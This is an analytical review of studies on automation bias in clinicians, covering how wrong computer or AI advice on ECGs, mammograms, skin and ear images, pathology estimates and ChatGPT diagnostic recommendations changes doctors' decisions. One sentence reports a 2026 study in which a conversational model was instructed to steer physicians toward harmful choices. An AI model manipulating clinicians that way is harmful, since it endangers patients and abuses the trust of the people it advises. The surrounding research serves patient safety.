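An ECG machine can print a diagnosis on the tracing, so the doctor sees the evidence and the computer's interpretation together. In Tsai's study, when the computer's interpretation was wrong, physicians were right in 48% of readings if they saw it and 57% if they did not. There were so few readings that the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. However, physicians agreed with the wrong interpretation more often when they saw it.

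Southern and Arnsten measured how residents read an ECG separately from what treatment they recommended. All the residents heard a short case and read the same tracing, and some also saw a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation did not significantly affect how residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended urgent revascularisation (a procedure to reopen a blocked artery), compared with 10% of those who did not. Southern and Arnsten concluded that studies which examine only the doctor's reading will underestimate the effect of computer errors on care.

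That conclusion seems right, but their claim that the computer did not affect the readings is too strong. Goddard's pooled counts appear to include two decisions per resident, one on the reading and one on treatment. Separating them implies that 28 of 56 residents with the wrong interpretation (50%) thought the ECG showed ischaemia (a lack of blood supply to the heart muscle), compared with 20 of 49 without it (41%). A trial with 105 people could easily miss a real difference of nine percentage points.

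Among residents who did read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% of those given the wrong interpretation recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those not given it. Perhaps seeing a matching interpretation from the computer made residents surer of a mistake they would have made anyway, and so readier to act on it. The numbers are small and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.048). If it holds up, wrong advice can do harm even when it changes nobody's diagnosis. The adoption and resistance rates would miss this harm completely, because the doctor's own diagnosis already matches the computer's.

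Later ECG research included heart specialists. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) compared cardiology fellows with fellows from other specialties and found that their confidence correlated poorly with how well they interpreted the tracings. Goddard's GPs used their confidence to decide when to defer to the computer's advice. A doctor who does this will defer in the wrong cases if her confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy.

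In *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, cardiologists and postgraduate trainees read ECGs twice, the second time with software that gathered relevant details from the patient's record but did not suggest a diagnosis. On the second reading, cardiologists gained an average of 9.4 right answers and 7.2 wrong ones, while trainees gained 6.9 right and 4.0 wrong. The cardiologists made more new errors than the trainees (p = 0.009), and these errors could not have come from following a wrong diagnosis by the software.

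### ILIAD and QMR

ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) are the closest forerunners of language models used for differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's illness. A doctor entered the patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list. ILIAD covered 920 diseases, gave an estimated probability for each suggestion and could propose next steps in the work-up. QMR covered 623 diseases, scored the links between findings and diseases on five-point scales and let the doctor compare two diseases side by side.

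Researchers had mostly tested such programs without doctors using them. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* tested ILIAD, QMR and two other programs on 105 hard cases, which were entered using the vocabulary that each developer provided. No program did best on every measure. A program that does well in such a test may still be of little help to a doctor, who has to decide which findings to enter and which suggestions to believe.

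Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, recruited 216 people at three American academic medical centres, divided equally among faculty members in general internal medicine, residents and fourth-year medical students. After training on one of two diagnostic programs, each participant worked through nine of 36 hard cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses in order, consulted the program and then wrote a second list. The researchers planted no errors, so any bad suggestions came from the program itself.

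The correct diagnosis was on the first list in 764 cases (39.5%) and on the second in 879 (45.4%). Participants added it in 232 cases and dropped it in about half as many (117). It appeared on neither list in nearly half of all cases.

Participants dropped the correct diagnosis in 15% of the cases where they had listed it at first, and added it in 20% of the cases where they had not. These figures include cases whether or not the program's own list contained the correct diagnosis, so they are not rates of adopting or resisting its advice. Participants added and dropped many correct diagnoses, which left a small net gain of under six percentage points.

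Dropping a diagnosis from a list is less serious than giving up a single answer. A doctor might drop her fifth guess, which she would never have acted on, to make room for one of the program's suggestions, but she might also drop the one disease that nobody else will think to test for. A correct diagnosis at the bottom of the second list counts as a gain even if the doctor thinks it unlikely. The average quality score for the lists rose only slightly, from 5.7 to 6.1.

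Goddard describes the 117 losses as correct decisions that doctors gave up in favour of the program's wrong advice. The study cannot show that the advice caused these losses, because no group wrote a second list without consulting a program, and some cardiologists abandoned right answers when they reread their ECGs without any wrong advice. Some of the 232 gains may also have come from doctors reconsidering their answers, so the missing control group weakens the evidence for benefit as much as the evidence for harm.

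Friedman and colleagues found larger improvements among students than among residents and faculty, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). Students had probably missed more diagnoses that the program could supply. Faculty may also have been slower to take its suggestions, as Goddard's experienced GPs were. A smaller net gain is compatible with either explanation, but the two have different implications for patients, since a doctor who doesn't need the advice loses nothing by ignoring it.

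QMR improved the quality of participants' lists about twice as much as ILIAD did (effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.20), even though it covered fewer diseases. A single rate of harmful reversal from this experiment would therefore be a poor guide to diagnostic software in general, let alone to language models.

Other before-and-after studies in Goddard's review reported harmful reversals at similar rates. Berner (2003), who also studied a diagnostic program, found them in 8% of cases and noted that doctors were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. McKibbon (2006) found them in 11% of cases when physicians looked up answers in electronic resources of their own choosing, even though searching for information oneself is supposed to be the remedy for automation bias.

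### From the experiments to practice

The best evidence that wrong advice causes errors comes from trials that compared decisions made with and without advice, such as those by Lyell and colleagues and by Southern and Arnsten. Because the experimenters controlled who saw which advice, the advice is the most plausible cause of the errors. The effect was in the same direction for an alert and for a printed diagnosis.

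These experiments don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the experimenters chose how often the advice was wrong. Goddard made it wrong in three out of ten cases, and Lyell and colleagues made it wrong in half of the scenarios with alerts. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that was wrong that often. Doctors do miss computer errors in ordinary work. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of Swedish primary care, physicians left 36 of 89 false readings uncorrected, but nobody knows how many of the 36 they would have misread without the computer's reading.

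Few of the experiments also tested specialists on hard cases in their own field. The closest match was the faculty members in Friedman and colleagues' study, who were general internists working on cases that most participants could not diagnose. Their smaller gains cannot show how a cardiologist would respond to wrong advice about a rare heart disease, where she knows much more than the average doctor but may still need help.

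None of the software gave reasons for its advice in free text, as a language model does. The GPs in Goddard's experiment saw a recommended prescription, and when she asked what they wanted from decision support, their most common request was a rationale for the advice. A rationale would have given them something to check, but it might also have made the wrong recommendations more convincing, and her experiment didn't test which effect would be larger.

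## Experiments with AI advice on medical images

Experiments on reading medical images are a good way to test whether expertise protects doctors from wrong advice, because specialists can do the task much as they do it at work. A radiologist reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) has the same image as the software and may have spent years learning to read such images, so one might expect her to notice when the software is wrong.

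Older research on computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, gave some reason to doubt this. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that readers using CAD were more likely to miss a cancer if the software had missed it. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed readings by 50 professionals and found that CAD helped with the easier cancers but made the six most skilled readers worse at the difficult ones. Even excellent readers are unsure about some cases, and Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, cite the explanation that radiologists rely on the software more when they are unsure of their own decision.

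### A sham AI for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a sham AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The screen looked like real software and could display a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking suspicious areas), according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

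The table combines the accuracy results with the average years of experience given in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
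| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

The figures also give a rough idea of how well each group could tell good advice from bad. A reader who gives a wrong rating despite right advice must have overruled it, so inexperienced readers overruled right advice in about 20% of cases. They corrected wrong advice in about 20% of cases too. The very experienced readers overruled right advice in about 18% of cases and corrected wrong advice in 45.5%, which looks like real discernment. (The comparison is a little unfair to both groups, because a reader can reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.)

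However, the very experienced group had only five members, who together made 60 ratings with wrong advice, so their average could easily reflect a few unusually sceptical people.

A second problem is that nobody read the mammograms without advice. Suppose that on the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, very experienced readers would have been right 70% of the time alone and inexperienced readers 45%. The wrong advice would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The experienced readers would still have scored higher, but only because they were better at reading mammograms, not because they were better at resisting wrong advice. The true unaided figures could be higher or lower, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

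Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far readers leaned towards the wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was too high, making the breast look more suspicious than it was, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Experience therefore seems to help against false alarms, but it may help less against false reassurance, which is the more dangerous error in cancer screening.

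### Years of practice

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) also tested participants without AI advice, which the mammogram experiment did not do. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants first had 30 seconds per image to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same images in a new order, with invented AI probabilities that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

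Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three images with wrong advice, it fell from 41% to 25%, and it fell in every group:

| Clinical experience | People | Accuracy on the three images, alone | Accuracy with wrong advice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| 5 years or less | 78 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 20 |

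The most experienced doctors scored highest when the advice was wrong, but their scores also fell by the most percentage points. This resembles the hypothetical case above, in which experienced readers score higher with wrong advice because they were more accurate to begin with.

Hedman and colleagues wrote that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They based this on an index of automation bias, which was 0.9 for these doctors and 1.4 for students, and treated values above 1 as a sign that the AI had misled people. The index appears to be the number of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice divided by the number they kept. For all participants, those numbers are 174 and 148, which gives the reported overall value of 1.2. If so, incorrect suggestions did mislead the most experienced doctors, because a score of 0.9 means that they gave up about 47%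 of the right answers that the AI contradicted, compared with 58% for students.

The same method gives estimated adoption rates of about 60% for right advice and 47% for wrong advice among the most experienced doctors, compared with 48% and 58% among students. Experience seems to have helped doctors tell right advice from wrong, but only slightly.

These estimates are rough. The three images with wrong advice were harder than the rest, so people may have been readier to change their answers on them whatever the AI suggested. The published counts imply 78% accuracy with right advice, but the published accuracy figure is 83%, so the true adoption rates could be higher. The experienced participants were general practitioners and general practice trainees with years of clinical work, but they were not ear specialists.

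Larger differences in experience did not always have a measurable effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, whose team included Dratsch and another researcher from the sham AI experiment, asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammogram cases. The radiologists had to press a button to see the AI's suggestions, and eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. They gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not vary significantly with how often or how recently they had read mammograms.

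However, more than half of these radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the sample may have had too few experts to reveal an effect. As a group, they were also not very good at judging when to disagree with the AI. When they did disagree, they were right only 30% of the time. Overall, they were right in 64% of ratings, but would have been right in 73% if they had copied every suggestion.

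More than half of the ratings that were too low came after the radiologist had opened a suggestion that was also too low. Of the ratings that were too high, the largest share (46%) came from radiologists who had seen a correct suggestion and chosen a higher rating. So falsely reassuring advice seems to account for a larger share of missed findings than false alarms do of overdiagnosis.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers in Milan found a smaller gap between junior and senior readers than Dratsch and colleagues did. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When readers saw a wrong recommendation before making a decision, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had two radiologists, so the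 gap could come from individual habits rather than training.

Experience does not seem to reliably protect doctors from wrong AI advice. In the largest study of the question, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined how AI assistance affected 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. In skin cancer diagnosis, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

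In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, dermatologists improved least with AI and non-dermatologists most. As with the faculty members who tried ILIAD and QMR, the dermatologists' smaller gain doesn't show how well they would reject the software's mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, 12 board-certified dermatologists sorted images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone and then with a real AI classifier. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, but when they had been right and the classifier was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 39% of cases (95% confidence interval 23% to 56%).

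Those specialists were responding to a real system's mistakes in their own field, and they kept about six in ten of the right answers that the AI contradicted. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, the students kept about four in ten. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but together with the other results, these findings fit the view that expertise partly protects against automation bias.

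### Where experienced readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 cases alone, then interpreted the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The system's errors were real, but the researchers had deliberately chosen cases with many of them. It missed a cancer in 14 cases and flagged something harmless in 14.

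On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. The same readers were tested both ways, so the low figure can't be explained by the cancers being hard to see.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On the harmless cases that the AI had flagged, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. One possible reason is that the AI's prompts came with scores, and a low score reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's highest score was 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when working alone, but two did so with the AI.

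Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if no one trusted a particular prompt. Every reader did the AI round second, so the design can't rule out that some of the shift came from this or from seeing the cases again. Still, 32 points is a large fall to attribute to either.

The eye-tracking data test the attention account more directly. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On the AI's false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Both changes are in the direction the attention account predicts.

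The differences in fixation rate are also tiny. Readers typically spent about 25 seconds on a case with no prompts, and over that time the difference amounts to less than one fixation. This seems unlikely to explain most of the missed cancers, unless the skipped fixation was often the one that would have landed on the tumour. The rate for a whole case doesn't show whether that happened. Some readers may also have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, as in the "looking but not seeing" errors among prescribers.

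*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues' finding that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. This is also puzzling, because a reader who sees no prompt can't tell whether the AI has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the absence of a prompt makes her search less, she should do so in both situations. But the experiment had only six cases in which the AI correctly found nothing, so it could easily have missed the same change there.

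These readers also had little experience with the AI, which was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so they hadn't seen a long run of good advice that could make them complacent. In an editorial accompanying the journal paper, Paola Clauser raised the more worrying case of a radiologist who is used to a good system and doesn't notice when a software update makes it worse.

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a different eye-tracking study, in which AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists give more of their attention to suspicious areas. This shift in attention could help radiologists find cancers that the AI marks but make them more likely to miss those it doesn't.

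### Why some effects look small

The result of a pathology experiment looks mild compared with these losses. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, assessed the same images with an AI's estimate. Harmful reversals occurred in about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, but overall accuracy improved.

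The 7% in the pathology experiment looks mild mostly because, like Goddard's 5.2%, it is a share of all decisions, including those in which no harmful reversal was possible. By the same measure, the eardrum experiment had a rate of 3% (174 harmful reversals in 5,439 decisions). The rate for the 12 dermatologists was about 4%, since the AI contradicted a right answer in only 10% of cases and they followed it in 39% of those. So the pathology figure is, if anything, the highest of the three. A hospital needs the share of all decisions to estimate how many patients a system will harm, but testing whether doctors can resist wrong advice requires the share of cases in which they abandoned a right answer after the AI contradicted it.

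The task matters as well. A pathologist estimating a percentage can compromise with the AI, which a radiologist choosing a category often can't. Researchers measure this with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gives the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she copied it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of GPs assessing cancer risk in which the figure was about 54%. Moving halfway is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as good as the person asking, but it helps much less when the AI is badly wrong. If the pathologist's estimate of 40% is correct and the AI's is 80%,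 moving halfway gives her an error of 20 percentage points.

In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's first estimate. Participants had less time for half of the images. Harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the final estimates were further from the truth because participants relied more on the AI.

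Pathologists with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. Like Goddard's GPs, they may simply have been harder to persuade, rather than better at spotting bad advice.

The clearest case of low reliance comes from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists made 24 classifications each, before and after AI advice. Their average accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The benefit did not differ significantly between dermatologists early in their careers and those with more than about five years of practice.

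Wrong advice lowered these dermatologists' accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 16 in the eardrum experiment and 32 in Taib and colleagues' study, because they ignored nearly all the advice, including the good advice. If they were right 63% of the time before advice in both situations, right advice could have raised their accuracy by up to 37 points but raised it by 3, about 8% of the possible gain. Wrong advice could have lowered it by up to 63 points, so the 7-point loss was about 11% of the possible harm.

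Being suspicious of AI is not enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors advice on chest X-rays and labelled it as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy whichever label it carried.

In the Milan experiment, it made very little difference whether readers saw the AI's advice before or after reading the mammogram. They followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct reading for it in 33.9% of cases when they read the mammogram first. The second figure would be somewhat higher if it excluded cases in which the first reading was already wrong. With six readers, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from reading first, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.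 The order might still be expected to explain some of the spread in results, since a doctor who has already committed to an answer has something to defend. Older CAD research supports this to some extent. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite experiments in which poor software did significant damage when its marks were on the screen from the start.

The AI's error rate also varies widely between experiments, from three of 21 images in Hedman and colleagues' study to nearly half of the cases in Taib and colleagues'. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested student and qualified radiographers with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations, and participants' trust in it fell during the study. Experiments with many AI errors may therefore understate how much readers rely on AI at work.

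In real breast screening, readers very rarely meet a cancer that the AI has missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group, so there was no sign that relying on the AI led to more missed cancers overall. Even if the AI had overlooked all of these cancers in its group, a reader would have met such a case about once in 650 women, compared with about once in four cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The trial doesn't show how well readers caught the cancers that the AI failed to flag, because finding more of the flagged cancers could have offset missing more of the others.

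## Trials that plant errors in language-model advice

A language model's written argument can mislead doctors in ways a mark on a scan can't, for example by citing a test result that doesn't exist. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in language-model advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They first released the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and later published them in NEJM AI.

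### The trial in Pakistan

Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers. They could use their normal reference sources and, for each case, open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and left all six unmodified for the other 22.

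In the trial's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the researchers describe these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and expect trained doctors to be able to identify them. Bihorac (2026) gives an example in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram (a recording of the muscles' electrical activity) that the physicians had never received.

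A physician could catch this error by knowing that drooping eyelids and these antibodies point away from ALS, or by checking the case for the electromyogram, which requires no knowledge of neurology. This error was therefore fairly easy to spot for anyone who reread the case, though the other two may have been harder.

*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each case, a physician lists three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, names the most likely one and proposes up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earns one point. Findings, top diagnosis and next steps earn one point if they are partly right and two if they are fully right. Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group a physician belonged to.

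The registration presents this scheme as a way to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, but it measures the quality of the answer. A physician who recognized that the ALS recommendation was wrong but chose another wrong diagnosis would also lose marks, and the trial would count those lost marks as automation bias.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
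|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are a little larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

The wrong advice lowered scores on more than the final diagnosis. The top diagnosis earns at most two points per case, or between a tenth and a fifth of the total, depending on how one counts the other parts, so the fall in top diagnoses can explain only about two or three points of the 14-point gap in the reasoning score. The rest must come from the lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. A study that collected only a final diagnosis would have missed most of the gap.

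About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The planted errors evidently did not deter many physicians from consulting it, although the figure may include some who opened one recommendation and then stopped using ChatGPT. Physicians also chose when to look, which may matter because Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who see the AI's answer first defer to it more.

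### The gap on the flawed cases

The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, and the two groups received the same advice in three of them. If the errors had no effect on those three, the gap on the three flawed cases would be twice as large, or about 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the top diagnosis. Physicians with wrong advice would then have named the right top diagnosis in roughly 54% to 62% of those cases, depending on whether the estimate uses the adjusted or the raw gap.

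That doubling could be too high or too low. Physicians who noticed an error might have distrusted the next recommendation and rejected good advice, in which case some of the gap came from the unaltered cases. Or they might have become more careful and done better on those cases, in which case the loss on the flawed cases would be more than double the gap. A little evidence suggests that neither effect is large. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?*, a review, describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong diagnostic suggestions did not influence whether physicians accepted the suggestions that followed.

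The published standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) are 19.7 points for the group with unmodified advice and 30.5 for the group with errors. If the unaltered cases had the same average and spread in both groups, the standard deviation on the flawed cases works out at about 35 points. Some answers therefore probably lost most of their marks and others few or none, rather than every answer losing a few.

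One reason could be that some physicians never saw the errors. If about 30% did not open any recommendations, the whole 28-point gap came from the other 70%, and their average gap on the flawed cases would be about 40 points (28 divided by 0.7).

### Harm or lost help

Because the trial had no unaided group, its difference in scores combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. A physician who would have recognised myasthenia gravis on her own, but changes her mind after reading the wrong advice about ALS, gets the same low score as one who would not have made the diagnosis anyway.

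Trials that did include unaided groups suggest how much correct advice might help, but their results differ widely. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed similar cases under the same time limit. Those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used a very similar scoring scheme with 50 physicians in the United States in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that their median scores were 76% with a model and 74% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

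Bihorac cites a 2023 study of wrong advice in which Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate with these predictions than they were unaided. The AI read chest X-rays and was not a language model, but the study compared wrong advice with unaided work, which the trial in Pakistan did not do.

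Each of these figures splits the estimated 28-point gap on the flawed cases differently:

| Assumption borrowed from | Gain from right advice | Harm from wrong advice | Advice helps on average if it is wrong in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| the earlier trial in Pakistan | 27.5 points | 0.5 points | 98% of cases |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 16.7 points | 11.3 points | 60% of cases |
| Goh and colleagues | 2 points | 26 points | 7% of cases |

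The last column shows the error rate at which gains and losses cancel out, which is the gain from right advice divided by 28. On the first row's assumptions, the group that received errors in half its cases still scored about 13 points higher than it would have without ChatGPT, but on the last row's assumptions it scored 12 points lower. The trial result is therefore compatible both with advice that doctors should nearly always have and with advice that is dangerous unless it is right at least 93% of the time.

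The first row is most like the trial, because the country, training and time limit were the same. But the cases may not have been equally hard. Unaided physicians in the earlier trial scored 42.6%, whereas physicians with wrong advice scored about 57% to 62% by the estimates above. Either a recommendation with a planted error is better than none, which is possible if the rest of it is sound, or the new cases were easier. If they were easier, physicians had less to gain from correct advice and more right answers to lose to wrong advice, so the rows further down the table are more accurate.

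The split can vary even within one study. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, participants did worse with incorrect alerts than with correct ones. Harm relative to working unaided made up less than half of that gap when the system failed to give a warning, but nearly all of it when the system gave a false alarm.

Qazi and colleagues could learn something about unaided performance from the physicians who chose not to consult ChatGPT. But those physicians may have been more confident or more able than the others, so their scores would not show how the others would have done alone.

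### Wrong in half the cases

Physicians had little time to become complacent during the trial because the advice was wrong so often. Three of the six cases, presented in random order, came with flawed advice, so a physician saw an average of 0.75 sound recommendations before the first flawed one. However, physicians may have already trusted ChatGPT from their own use of it.

The average loss also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were wrong in 5% of cases and each error still lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, not 14. If the attention account is right, physicians would check such a model less, so the loss per error might exceed 28 points. But even if each error wiped out the full 85 points that physicians scored with good advice, the average loss would be only about four points. A hospital would have trouble noticing a drop that small in its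 overall results, even though the losses for the affected patients would be very large.

### Who took part

The trial was open to any doctor with full or provisional registration and an MBBS, the basic medical degree in Pakistan. New graduates and doctors without a specialty could therefore join. Everyone received the same six cases, so the trial did not test specialists in their own fields.

The result is more worrying because the physicians had 20 hours of training. But as Bihorac points out, all of them took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

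In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians, each in their own field, and found that experience did not clearly protect them. But the researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards harmful choices, which is a different danger from ordinary error.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

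Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague misleads doctors too, so the trial does not isolate a bias towards machines. If a senior neurologist had told the physicians that the woman with drooping eyelids had ALS, many of them would probably have believed the diagnosis. If the neurologist would have misled as many physicians as the language model did, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice in general rather than automation bias.

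Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment is on the side of this objection, since wrong advice did harm there whichever label it carried.

The best reply is that the practical warning holds even if doctors defer just as much to colleagues. A patient whose myasthenia gravis goes untreated is still harmed, even if a colleague could have made the same mistake. A doctor might ask a neurologist about one patient a week, but she can ask ChatGPT about every patient, at any hour, so equal deference to both could lead to many more errors from the model. Over the years she may also learn which colleagues are careless about which diseases, which is harder to learn about a model that the developer replaces every few months.

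Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations lowered performance "by inducing automation bias". Physicians in their trial did do worse with flawed recommendations than with sound ones, but the design doesn't show that the cause was anything specific to automation.

To test for a bias towards machines, researchers would need to give some physicians the same recommendations, including the errors, but tell them that a colleague had written them. If wrong advice lowered scores more under the AI label, and right advice did not raise them correspondingly more, physicians would be biased towards machines. If they followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, they would be giving it more weight, which might be sensible. Comparison with a group given no advice would show how much the wrong advice lowered scores under each label.

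A trial comparing the effect of errors under one label with their effect under another would have to be considerably larger. Qazi and colleagues planned for 50 physicians, calculating that this was enough to detect a difference of 8 points between two groups. Comparing the two effects means estimating a difference between two differences. If each physician saw only one label and one kind of advice, detecting the same 8 points would take about four times as many physicians, or roughly 200.

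A fair comparison between advice from a colleague and advice from ChatGPT would use errors of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to a real finding, rather than invented facts. If a colleague mentions an electromyogram that is missing from the notes, she may well have seen the result, so believing her is reasonable. ChatGPT could not have tested the patient, so the same sentence from ChatGPT should have made physicians suspicious.

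### Checking drafts instead of making a diagnosis

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. These physicians started from the AI's text, whereas those in Qazi and colleagues' trial could ignore the recommendations. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

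On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. (That physician need not have been exceptional. If everyone had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch them all.)

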